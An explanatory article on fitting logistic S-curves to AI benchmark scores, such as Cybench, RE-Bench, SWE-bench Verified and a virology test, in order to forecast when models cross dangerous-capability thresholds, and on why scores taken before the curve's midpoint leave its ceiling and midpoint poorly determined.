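# Fitting S-curves to AI capability test scores before the midpoint

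## What does it mean to fit an S-curve to a capability test?

Developers of large AI models test each new model on fixed sets of tasks, called suites, to learn what it can do and, in a few domains, whether it could help somebody cause serious harm. The result is usually a pass rate, the share of a suite's tasks that the model completes. On many older suites, the best pass rate to date rose slowly at first, then steeply, then levelled off near the top. Forecasters therefore often draw a curve of this shape, called an S-curve, through the scores so far. From it they read the ceiling, which is the level at which the curve flattens; the midpoint, which is the date when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing; and the crossing date, when the curve reaches a score that they treat as a sign of dangerous capability.

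### Suites and thresholds

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes forecasts of this kind for the first three suites below. The fourth suite covers biology.

- Cybench tests cyberattack skill. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, took 40 professional-level tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, where contestants exploit a flaw in a system to retrieve a secret string. The right string earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
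- RE-Bench tests AI research skill with seven machine-learning engineering problems, each eight hours long. It comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided.
- SWE-bench Verified tests software skill on real issues from large open-source projects such as Django, with an automatic check of each solution.
- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical troubleshooting of laboratory experiments with viruses, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

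A pass rate depends not only on the model but also heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing time that testers use to draw out the model's best performance. With a deliberately simple setup, Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best public setup with the same model reached 62.2%. The pass rate also depends on which version of the test is used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives VCT results for text questions only, leaving out 172 of 279 questions because they need images, so its score should not be plotted with scores on the full test.

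RE-Bench's original scores are continuous rather than pass rates, and a score of 1 means parity with human experts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) turned each run into a pass or a fail by comparing its score with the average for human runs lasting seven to nine hours. On METR's pass-or-fail data, Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 97%.

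Developers care about the crossing date because it determines when they need safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, its member firms' safety frameworks require them to decide in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, test for them, and add safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gives an example. One level in Anthropic's framework is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached that level, so it runs real-time classifiers on the model's use, controls who may be exempt from them, pays outsiders for finding holes, and guards the model's weights against theft. A company cannot put all of this in place in a week, so advance warning is useful.

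A level of this sort is a description in words. Anthropic judges it from expert red-teaming and trials with human participants, as well as from suites such as the VCT, and admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has passed. A curve needs a number, so somebody has to choose a score, the threshold θ, to stand in for the description. The choice can be fairly loose. Pimpale and colleagues used 90% for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and called it an arbitrary marker of strong performance.

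### The logistic curve and the crossing date

The commonest S-curve is the logistic:

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here y(t) is the pass rate at date t, and L is the ceiling. The growth rate k sets how fast the curve rises early on, and t0 is the midpoint, the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) also writes the curve as a law of growth, y′ = k(1 − y/L)y, where y′ is the speed at which the score y rises. While y is small compared with the ceiling L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential at rate k. As y nears L, that term approaches zero and growth slows to almost nothing. If k is 2 per year, the score doubles about every four months in the early phase and takes about 2.2 years to climb from a tenth of the ceiling to nine tenths.

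To fit the curve, a forecaster lists models by release date and usually keeps only the frontier scores, the best that any model has reached up to each date. A computer then searches for the values of L, k and t0 that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the points. When a new model comes out, the forecaster adds its score and repeats the process, which is called a refit.

The crossing date t* follows from setting the curve equal to the threshold:

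θ = L / (1 + exp(−k(t* − t0)))

exp(−k(t* − t0)) = (L − θ)/θ

t* = t0 + (1/k) ln(θ/(L − θ))

The logarithm is defined only if the ceiling L exceeds the threshold θ. Otherwise, the curve never crosses the threshold. If θ is less than half of L, the logarithm is negative and the curve crosses the threshold before its midpoint.

Suppose that k = 2 per year, that the midpoint falls in mid-2026, and that the threshold is 80%.

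| Ceiling L | ln(θ/(L − θ)) | Wait after the midpoint | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | ln 4 = 1.39 | 0.69 years | March 2027 |
| 90% | ln 8 = 2.08 | 1.04 years | July 2027 |
| 85% | ln 16 = 2.77 | 1.39 years | November 2027 |
| 81% | ln 80 = 4.38 | 2.19 years | September 2028 |
| 75% | does not exist | – | never |

Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 85% exactly doubles the wait. The crossing date moves by 1/(k(L − θ)) for each unit of ceiling, so the effect grows as the ceiling approaches the threshold. One percentage point moves the date by about nine days near a ceiling of 100%, by about five weeks near 85%, and potentially by years close to the threshold. The other two parameters have simpler effects. A midpoint three months later delays the crossing by three months, and halving k doubles the wait.

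All five rows have the same growth rate and midpoint, and differ only in the ceiling. The ceiling and the midpoint are the two parameters that scores from before the midpoint can hardly determine.

### Three uses of the same formula

The S-curve described so far plots score against date. Researchers also use the logistic to plot score against a model's general ability, and success against the length of a task. The formula is nearly the same each time, so the plots are easy to confuse.

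Score against general ability is the relationship that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used to put 179 models and 38 suites on one scale. They gave each model m a capability C and each suite b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

A model whose capability equals the suite's difficulty scores 50%, so this curve also has a midpoint. The midpoint is a level of capability, and the formula doesn't include dates.

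If the capability of the best models rises in a straight line over time, substituting that line into the formula gives a logistic in calendar time, whose growth rate k is α multiplied by the yearly gain in capability. Ho and colleagues estimated that gain at 0.55 units a year, so a suite would need a slope of about 3.6 to show the k = 2 of the worked example. Pimpale and colleagues took a similar approach to forecasting. They fitted a straight line from release date to a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and then a logistic from rating to score. One advantage is that the logistic step can use every model with a rating and a score, including weak ones, whereas a direct fit of frontier score against date has only a handful of points.

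Success against task length is METR's method. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on each task, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a separate curve for each model:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β is the steepness of the curve for that model, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The curve falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the horizon of GPT-4, a model from 2023, at 4 minutes. They also stress that release dates play no part in the fit. METR uses the dates only in the next step, when it plots the horizons against them. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon in that plot and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days. METR's logistic is therefore not a forecast that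 progress will level off, although someone who hears that "METR fits a logistic" might think it is.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) mixes these uses by modeling time horizons themselves as an S-curve in calendar time. The curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. A pass rate cannot exceed 100% however much AI improves, but a time horizon has no built-in maximum, so a ceiling on it is a claim about AI progress that needs its own evidence.

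Bounded and unbounded measures can also describe the same progress. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) includes a simple model in which a task consists of n independent steps and the AI gets each step wrong with probability ε. The chance of finishing the task is (1 − ε) to the power n. At an error rate of 1% per step, the AI has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 0.5%, it has an even chance of completing about 138. Halving the error rate would therefore double the horizon, but would raise the score on a suite of single steps only from 99% to 99.5%, at the flat top of the curve.

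### Why forecasters use S-curves, and where they put the ceiling

The plainest reason to use an S-curve is that pass rates cannot exceed 100%. A straight line or an exponential fitted to rising pass rates will eventually cross that limit, but a logistic with a suitable ceiling will not. Ho and colleagues also give a rough explanation of the shape. A model scores about 0% on a suite that is far too hard for it and about 100% on one that is far too easy, and in between its score rises roughly in proportion to its capability. Smoothing the two corners gives an S. The curve is also easy to use, since it has three parameters that ordinary software can fit, and Sandberg and colleagues note its long record in fields such as technology diffusion and epidemics.

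Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* charts model scores on multiple-choice biology tests. Models were mostly below human experts in early 2023 and soon afterwards came close to a perfect score on most of the tests, though the VCT was still an exception at the time. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months.

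This history supports an S-shape only loosely. Any score that begins near the bottom of a bounded scale and ends near the top must bend somewhere, and many curves do that. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared a logistic, a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S) and a straight line on the frontier scores of five well-known suites, using a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The logistic did best on MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), the Gompertz on HumanEval (programming), and the straight line on GSM8K and MATH (both mathematics). Each suite had between seven and ten data points, and most of the margins were tiny. An S-curve did clearly better than a line only on GPQA Diamond, and the logistic and the Gompertz did about equally well on every suite.

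A forecaster who chooses the logistic still has to decide how to set its ceiling, L. One option is to fix L at 100%. This leaves two parameters to estimate and makes the fit very simple, because the log-odds of the pass rate, ln(p/(1 − p)), then equal k(t − t0), a straight line in time with slope k that crosses zero at the midpoint, t0. But it also assumes that the pass rate will eventually cross every threshold below 100%, which may be wrong because faulty tasks can keep even a perfect model from scoring 100%.

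Pimpale and colleagues fixed the ceiling at 100% for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. For RE-Bench, where scores can exceed the expert level of 1, they set it at 1.67, the average of the RE-Bench team's own estimates of the best achievable result on each task. Their RE-Bench threshold was 1, so the logarithm in the crossing-date formula is 0.40. With a ceiling of 1.2 and the same k and t0, the logarithm would be 1.61, and the time from the midpoint to the crossing would be four times as long.

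The alternative is to leave the ceiling free and estimate it from the scores along with the other parameters. Krakauer did this and got believable ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond. A free ceiling allows for faulty tasks and can return "never" when the scores support that answer. It can also give impossible results, such as the 104% ceiling fitted for HumanEval.

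## Why do early scores say so little about the ceiling and the midpoint?

Early scores show how fast a curve is climbing. Its ceiling and midpoint depend on how strongly the climb is held back, and while scores are low, this effect is too small to distinguish from ordinary test noise.

### Low on the curve, a logistic is nearly an exponential

The growth law is y′ = k(1 − y/L)y, where y is the score and L is the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues call the factor (1 − y/L) the damping term. At a score of 2%, it equals 0.98 if the ceiling is 100% and 0.96 if the ceiling is 50%, so growth is nearly exponential either way.

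The formula for the curve shows what this means for the parameters. Well before the midpoint, exp(−k(t − t0)) is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 from the denominator changes little:

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

y(t) ≈ L · exp(k(t − t0)) = L · exp(−k·t0) · exp(kt)

y(t) ≈ C · exp(kt), where C = L · exp(−k·t0)

On a logarithmic plot this is a straight line with slope k and height ln C at t = 0, so the early scores determine only k and C. The ceiling L and the midpoint t0 affect the line only through C, and a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Doubling L leaves C unchanged if t0 moves later by (ln 2)/k, which is one doubling time of the early growth. With k = 2 per year, a curve with a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint in early January predicts nearly the same early scores as a curve with a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint in early May.

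*Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) uses almost this formula as a textbook example of a model whose parameters no data can fully determine. Its version is θ1·exp(θ2x + θ3), where θ1 and θ3 affect the output only in combination. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) applies the limit to models of tumour growth and concludes that early measurements cannot identify the maximum size.

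The exponential is an approximation, though, so the early scores must contain some trace of the ceiling. Rearranging the logistic formula shows exactly how much:

y = C · exp(kt) · (1 − y/L)

The score falls short of the exponential by the fraction y/L. At a score of 5%, the shortfall is about a quarter of a percentage point if the ceiling is 100%, and just over half a point if the ceiling is 50%. That difference of 0.3 points is the only evidence a score of 5% can give about which ceiling is right. Even this overstates the evidence, because the forecaster doesn't know the exponential and has to estimate k and C from the same few scores.

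### Two curves with the same early scores

Suppose curve A has a ceiling of 100%, a growth rate of 1 per year and a midpoint at t = 0, with t in years. Curve B has a ceiling of 50%, a growth rate of 1.06 per year and a midpoint at t = −0.91.

| t | Curve A | Curve B | Gap (points) | Standard error on 40 tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.02 | 2.1 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.18 | 3.4 |
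| −2 | 11.9% | 12.0% | 0.06 | 5.1 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 23.8% | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 44.2% | 28.9 | 7.0 |

The last column treats a suite's tasks as a random draw from a larger pool of similar tasks. The standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is then √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 5% pass rate on 40 tasks, the size of Cybench, that is √(0.05 × 0.95/40) = 0.034, or 3.4 points. The gap between the curves at t = −3 is about a twentieth of that. A score on a 40-task suite moves in steps of 2.5 points, and both curves predict about two solved tasks at t = −3 and about five at t = −2. A suite would need roughly 14,500 tasks for the standard error to be as small as the gap at t = −3.

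Elicitation also adds noise, on top of sampling. A change in elicitation moved one model's score on SWE-bench Verified by nearly 30 points, as described above, and adding more tasks would not average that out.

At t = −1 the gap is still less than half the standard error, although curve B has almost reached its own midpoint. The gap doesn't become large enough for a test to detect until around t = 0. Curve A crosses a 60% threshold at t = ln(60/40) = 0.41, about five months after its midpoint, and curve B never crosses it. A forecaster who has the scores up to t = −2 therefore cannot tell whether the curve will cross 60% in 2.4 years or never.

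Halving curve A's ceiling and moving its midpoint one doubling time earlier gives approximately curve B. With k left at 1 and t0 at −0.69, the scores are 1.8%, 4.5% and 10.7%, which is slightly low by the third score because the lower ceiling has started to slow growth. Raising k by 6% and moving the midpoint slightly earlier restores the match, because the higher growth rate offsets the ceiling's small effect on these scores. Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues (2018), in *Supplementary Algorithms and Figures from Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability*, call this parameter compensation and show how it makes parameters unidentifiable. It also makes the estimate of k less accurate, but a 6% error in the growth rate is minor compared with a factor of two in the ceiling.

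### Which scores carry information about which parameter

Statisticians measure this with sensitivities. The sensitivity of a score to a parameter is how far the score moves when that parameter changes slightly and the others stay put. Banks, Dediu and Ernstberger (2007), in *Sensitivity Functions and Their Uses in Inverse Problems*, derive the sensitivities of a logistic described by its starting value, growth rate and ceiling. With t counted from the start, their formulas simplify to:

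sensitivity to L = (y/L)² · (1 − exp(−kt))

sensitivity to k = t · y · (1 − y/L)

The last factor in the first line soon approaches 1, so sensitivity to the ceiling is roughly the square of the fraction of the ceiling reached. It is 1/400 when the score is a twentieth of the ceiling, 1/4 at the midpoint, and close to 1 near the top. Sensitivity to the growth rate builds up earlier, then fades as y approaches L.

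Suppose a score is 5% three years after the start, with a growth rate of k = 1 and a ceiling of 100%. Cutting the growth rate by a tenth would lower the score by about 1.2 points, while cutting the ceiling by a tenth would lower it by 0.03 points. The same cut in the ceiling would lower a score of 50% by 2.6 points and a score of 90% by about 8 points.

The Fisher information matrix combines these effects. It sums, over all the scores, the products of each score's sensitivities divided by the variance of that score's noise. Preston and colleagues explain that the inverse of this matrix gives the approximate variance of the estimates, so the estimates are very uncertain in directions with little information.

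A score's sensitivity to the ceiling grows with the square of the score, so the information about the ceiling rises very steeply with the score. If k and C are known, one score of 20% on a suite with a ceiling of 100% carries about 75 times as much information about the ceiling as one score of 5%, even after allowing for the larger sampling error at 20%. Testing more weak models is therefore a poor substitute for waiting for a stronger one.

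Sandberg and colleagues report that Daly and colleagues found this reversal in a sigmoid growth model. Early on, the curve responded to the growth rate and was largely insensitive to the ceiling. Past the midpoint, it responded to the ceiling and was largely insensitive to the growth rate. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, found the same pattern in simulated epidemics. Of the parameters in their generalized logistic model, the data constrained the final size of the epidemic least. Its uncertainty dropped sharply once the data extended past the peak in new cases, which is the midpoint of the cumulative curve.

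Banks and colleagues also simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 17.5, a growth rate of 0.7 and a midpoint shortly after t = 7. They then fitted it using data from one stretch at a time, starting the computer's search from four different guesses. They added no noise, so the only errors were tiny ones from the numerical solver.

- With data from t = 0 to 1, all four growth rates came out between 0.697 and 0.704. The four ceilings were 10.7, 16.9, 26.8 and 34.2.
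- With data from t = 1 to 15, which includes the midpoint, all four fits recovered both parameters almost perfectly.
- With data from t = 15 to 25, near the top, all four ceilings were within 0.02 of the truth, but the growth rates ranged from 0.55 to 1.78.

The earliest stretch is a harsh test because the curve had reached only about 1% of its ceiling by t = 1. A forecaster with AI scores of 10% or 20% is better placed, but must also deal with real noise. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) looks at a less extreme case, using simulated data based on a regrowing coral reef. The simulated reef has about 8% cover at the first observation date, and its ceiling is about 80%. The paper suggests that observations this far below the ceiling may contain effectively no information about it.

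### The trench of equally good fits

Fitting an S-curve is like finding the lowest point on a map. Possible ceilings run along one side and possible midpoints along the other, and the height at each point is the average squared gap between the scores and the best curve with that ceiling and midpoint. When the scores cover the whole curve, the map has one clear hollow.

Sandberg and colleagues drew such maps for a slightly noisy S-curve as more data came in. At first, a vast region was about equally low. The region then narrowed to a long trench with an almost level floor. A single lowest point stood out only when enough of the curve was visible.

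The pairs of ceiling L and midpoint t0 that fit the early scores about equally well roughly follow L = C·exp(k·t0), so higher ceilings go with later midpoints. The curves below all pass exactly through curve A's scores at t = −4 and t = −2 and differ only slightly in between.

| Ceiling | Growth rate | Midpoint | Score at t = −3 | Crosses 60% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.17 | −1.64 | 5.1% | never |
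| 50% | 1.06 | −0.91 | 4.9% | never |
| 70% | 1.03 | −0.46 | 4.8% | t = 1.29 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 4.7% | t = 0.41 |
| none (pure exponential) | 0.95 | none | 4.6% | t = −0.29 |

A difference of half a percentage point in the middle score separates a ceiling of 30% from no ceiling at all. Fitting software will still report one best curve, because one combination of ceiling and midpoint always fits very slightly better than the rest, but which one it is depends largely on noise. When a new model's score is added, the best-fitting ceiling and midpoint can therefore move a long way, even if the new score is unsurprising. Very different ceilings probably also fit the earliest data almost equally well in the work by Banks and colleagues, since four searches through identical data stopped at four different ceilings.

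A high R², the usual measure of how closely a curve fits the data, doesn't show that the scores determine the ceiling, because every curve in the table would have a high R². The profile likelihood, which Preston and colleagues describe, is a more useful check. The forecaster fixes the ceiling at one value, refits the other parameters, records how well the curve fits, and repeats this for many ceilings. If the fit barely changes across these ceilings, the scores have not determined the ceiling.

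The trench affects short-range forecasts less. One year after the last score, at t = −1, the curves with ceilings of 50%, 70% and 100% give scores of 24%, 25% and 27%. Preston and colleagues point out that a combination of parameters can be well determined when the separate parameters are not, and here k and C are enough to forecast the near future. Preston and colleagues also warn that a parameter with no visible effect in the range of the data can become critical when somebody uses the model outside that range, as we do when we predict a crossing date near the ceiling.

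### Perfect data can fail too

So far the obstacle has been noise. A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine it, and weakly identifiable if it meets that condition but realistic data barely constrain it. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable no matter how early the data stop. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues, 2025) uses computer algebra to prove that several relatives of the logistic, including the Richards and Gompertz curves, are structurally identifiable from perfect records of new cases. On this view, the only problem with early scores is weak identifiability, which a large enough test suite would in principle fix.

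Sandberg and colleagues show that this is too optimistic. They replace the logistic's damping term with a general function H:

y′ = k · H(y) · y

H equals 1 when the score is zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling. The logistic is the special case H = 1 − y/L, in which the damping grows in a straight line from the very start. A test with a maximum score needs some damping eventually, but nothing requires it to follow that line. One alternative is

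H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

Here the score grows at the full rate k until it reaches half the ceiling, L/2, and damping begins only then. Below L/2 the curve is exactly exponential, without the small shortfall that a logistic would show. Growth in points per year peaks at L/2, so that is the midpoint. Scores from before the midpoint therefore do not depend on L, and even infinitely many noise-free ones would not help estimate it.

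Suppose a score has grown exponentially at k = 1 per year and now stands at 20%. Its history so far would be the same whether the ceiling is 50% or 100%. If the ceiling is 50%, growth stays exponential until the score reaches the midpoint of 25% in under three months, and the score never reaches 60%. If the ceiling is 100%, growth stays exponential until the score reaches the midpoint of 50% in 11 months, and the score passes 60% about two months later.

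A sharp corner in H is artificial, and a smoother function would show some damping earlier. Sandberg and colleagues offer functions with sharp corners only as crude approximations to real cases, but they explain why damping might appear late. The standard account of technology adoption divides buyers into groups, from innovators and early adopters to laggards. All the early data come from the first groups, but the later groups determine the midpoint and the ceiling. If the later groups behave differently, early sales provide no information about them. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics, each in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. The two simulations used quite different immunity levels and incubation periods, yet their case counts matched for 18 days before diverging widely. Scores on a test suite could behave similarly if the tasks that models solve first differ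 in kind from the rest.

Even scores that reach the midpoint don't determine the ceiling if the shape of the damping is unknown. Sandberg and colleagues plot curves that all follow the same logistic up to a score of 50% and then slow by different amounts. When the damping after that point is 1, 1.5, 2 or 3 times as steep as the logistic's, the ceilings are 100%, 83%, 75% and 67%, respectively.

Many forecasters fix the ceiling at 100%, which removes the trench because C, k and the damping function then determine the midpoint. A logistic reaches its midpoint when the early exponential, extended forward, would reach L. With H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), the midpoint comes when the exponential reaches L/2, one doubling time sooner. At k = 2 per year, the difference is about four months, which is tolerable for many purposes. The larger risk is that the real ceiling is below 100%.

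### Don't three exact scores determine a logistic?

They do. A logistic has three parameters, and Sandberg and colleagues accept that three noise-free values are enough to find them, however early they come. For scores y1, y2 and y3 at equally spaced dates, the ceiling is

L = (1/y1 + 1/y3 − 2/y2) / (1/(y1·y3) − 1/y2²)

The formula returns a ceiling of 100% from curve A's scores at t = −4, −3 and −2 in full precision, but 151% when those scores are rounded to 1.8%, 4.7% and 11.9%. Changing the middle score to 4.8% lowers the estimated ceiling to 68%, and changing it to 4.9% lowers it to 46%. At 4.6%, no logistic passes through the three scores because they grow faster than an exponential. On a 40-task suite, solving one more task raises the score by 2.5 points, which is 25 times the 0.1-point step between these middle scores.

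The argument also assumes that the process is logistic. Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025), in *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, tested what happens when it is not. They simulated cells multiplying until they filled a dish, using the damping function H = 1 − (y/L)², and then fitted an ordinary logistic. The fits were excellent and the growth rate estimates looked precise, but the estimates depended strongly on the starting number of cells, even though the true growth rate never changed. These fits used data from the whole curve, so fitting the wrong formula to early scores alone is unlikely to do better.

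Browning and colleagues note that fitting the exponent in H to the data, instead of fixing it at 1 or 2, makes the parameters hard to identify again, because the exponent and the growth rate compensate for each other. A forecaster who assumes the logistic can get narrower error bars than one who allows for doubt about the curve's shape, but the scores alone don't justify the narrower ones. Sandberg and colleagues use the term "spurious certainty" for the result of simply assuming an identifiable curve.

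AI test scores are little help in choosing the curve's shape. In Krakauer's comparison, the logistic and the Gompertz curve fitted about equally well on all five suites. But a logistic is steepest at half its ceiling, and a Gompertz curve at about 37% of its ceiling. If scores on a suite rose fastest at 37%, the ceiling would be 74% under a logistic and about 100% under a Gompertz curve.

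## How much of the curve must be seen before a fit can be trusted?

Researchers can answer this question with simulations. They generate noisy scores from an S-curve with a known ceiling, hide the scores after a certain date, fit a new curve to the rest and compare the two ceilings. How closely the ceilings match depends on how much of the curve is visible, how noisy the scores are and how many there are.

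### Half the curve, measured accurately

The forecasters Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker ran some 35,000 fits to simulated data, which Modis reports in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). His rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the ceiling will be uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence.

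Modis has given different confidence levels. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives 95%, based on 40,000 fits. *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), a page of excerpts from his 1992 book, gives "nine times out of ten". The 90% figure is safer to use because it appears in both the study's abstract and the book. At that level, about one forecast in ten misses by more than 20%, even under these conditions.

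An error of 20% is also large for anyone who wants a crossing date. Suppose the fitted ceiling is 90% and the threshold is 80%. The true ceiling could then be anywhere from 72% to the test's maximum of 100%. With the growth rate and midpoint from the earlier worked example, the score could cross the threshold in March 2027, at any later date, or never.

AI test scores rarely meet the accuracy condition. Limiting sampling error to 10% of the score requires 100(1 − p)/p tasks, where p is the pass rate. That is 1,900 tasks at a score of 5%, 400 at 20% and 100 at 50%. A 40-task suite such as Cybench is this accurate only at scores above 71%.

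The rule also leaves out the number of scores, which matters a lot. The suites in Krakauer's comparison had seven to ten scores each. The table below gives approximate standard errors for the ceiling, calculated from the Fisher information matrix, for nine scores evenly spaced in time and starting at 1.8%. The true curve is a logistic with a ceiling of 100%, and the forecaster estimates all three parameters.

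| Latest score | Standard error of the ceiling, 10% error per score | Standard error of the ceiling, 100-task suite |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67 points | 172 points |
| 50% | 34 points | 66 points |
| 73% | 17 points | 20 points |
| 88% | 10 points | 8 points |
| 95% | 8 points | 3 points |

The approximation works only for small errors, so the largest entries mean only that the scores put no useful limit on the ceiling. Modis's rule implies a standard error of about 12 points at the halfway mark. With nine scores, the standard error is 34 points, and reducing it to 12 would take about 70 scores. No AI suite has 70 successive frontier scores from before its midpoint.

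Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, ran a smaller simulation with noisier data. The true curve had a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and a midpoint at t = 0. Cook drew 16 random dates and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, roughly the sampling error of a 100-task suite at a score of 50%. Cook planned to repeat this 1,000 times and record the range of fitted ceilings.

- With dates from −5 to −2, the software stopped without finding a best fit.
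- With dates from −5 to 0, the midpoint, it failed again.
- With dates up to 2, when the curve is at 88% of its ceiling, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70.
- With dates up to 3, at 95% of the ceiling, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

These ranges include the worst cases, so a typical fit did better. Adding more points narrowed the ranges but did not fix the fits that had failed. A reader who replied to Cook fitted 10,000 points from the early part of the curve, using a method that always returns an answer. The growth rate was estimated at between 0.91 and 1.01, but the ceiling and the midpoint remained poorly determined.

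### Five scores before the midpoint

A trial by Sandberg and colleagues looks more encouraging. They used the same true curve as Cook, took five scores at t = −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, and added noise of the same size. They estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, which starts from a prior (how plausible each value is before seeing any data) and adjusts it to fit the scores. Over 500 repeats, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they gave the method the true growth rate, the average was 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

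The average errors of 4% and 12% from five early scores understate how far off a single forecast is likely to be. Over 500 repeats, estimates that are too high cancel estimates that are too low, but a forecaster has only one set of scores. Sandberg and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger. Combining the average error with the spread of the estimates gives a typical error for one estimate of √(0.12² + 0.14²) = 0.18 when the growth rate is unknown and √(0.04² + 0.19²) = 0.19 when it is known. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that knowing the growth rate improves the estimate, but it only brought the average closer to the truth and did not make a single estimate more accurate.

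The priors contribute even more. Sandberg and colleagues treated all ceilings from 0 to 2 as equally plausible, and did the same for midpoints from −4 to 4. Both ranges are centered on the true values, 1 and 0. Guessing the middle of the ceiling range without looking at any of the five scores would have given the correct ceiling every time and beaten both versions of the method. A ceiling range from 0 to 4 would have pulled the estimates toward 2 instead.

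The scores could do little to offset such a pull. The true values at the first three dates are 0.007, 0.018 and 0.047, all smaller than the noise. Curve B from the earlier comparison has half the true ceiling, yet it stays within about 0.03 of the true curve at all five dates. A typical set of five scores therefore favors the true ceiling over one half as high by odds of only about 1.2 to 1.

The prior for the growth rate ran from 0 to 4, so its center was twice the true value. This probably explains why the average came out low when the growth rate was unknown, because faster growth goes with a lower ceiling.

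### Low ceilings and midpoints close to the present

Fits made before the midpoint tend to underestimate the ceiling. Modis warns that with any program, the fitted curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noise makes this worse. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates tend to put the ceiling near twice the current value and the midpoint near the present. These are the same error, because a logistic's midpoint is at half its ceiling.

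In a simulation of a disease spreading among individual agents, researchers repeatedly fitted a logistic to the cumulative case count as the outbreak went on. Until the true midpoint, at about t = 20, the fitted midpoint kept moving later as the forecast date did, so a forecaster would have announced at almost every refit that growth was about to slow.

For a danger threshold, this error delays the warning. Suppose a suite follows curve A, the threshold is again 60%, and every fit puts the ceiling at twice the current score. No fit predicts a crossing until the actual score passes 30%, 15 months before the real crossing. At a score of 35%, the fit predicts a wait of 1.8 years, but the true wait is one year.

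An early fit depends heavily on the latest scores. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fitted logistics to French COVID-19 cases from March 4 to March 20, 2020. Leaving out days at the end of the series disturbed the fits more than leaving out days at the start, although R² stayed above 0.99. If the latest score falls a little below the trend by chance, the dip looks like the start of the slowdown, and the fitted ceiling is close to the current scores. If it falls above the trend, growth can look faster than exponential, and then no finite ceiling fits best. The fitting software either fails or stops at whatever limit the forecaster has set. If forecasters discard the failed fits, the ones that remain are those with low ceilings.

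Early fits can also overestimate the ceiling. Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, took Chinese regions where the first outbreak was already over and refitted a logistic curve to the case counts day by day. About ten days in, the fitted ceilings were usually 10 to 50 times too high. Even when the fit placed an outbreak exactly at its midpoint, the ceiling was 1.3 to 1.7 times too high.

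Their choice of curve may explain much of this. They call it logistic, but it rises early on as a power of time, and not exponentially:

N(t) = L · (t/c)^p / (1 + (t/c)^p)

Here c is the date at which the count reaches half the ceiling L, and p sets the steepness. Early growth on this curve is about p/t per day, so the percentage growth rate falls over time whether or not a ceiling is near. On an ordinary logistic, the growth rate falls only because of the ceiling. The direction of the error therefore depends on the curve as well as the data, which makes Modis's warning too general.

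Modis's remedy is to make several fits with different weights on the data points and keep the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates turned out 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the midpoint as a lower bound, or as an upper bound if there is reason to think that damping sets in strongly while scores are still low. Choosing between the two requires knowledge of the test.

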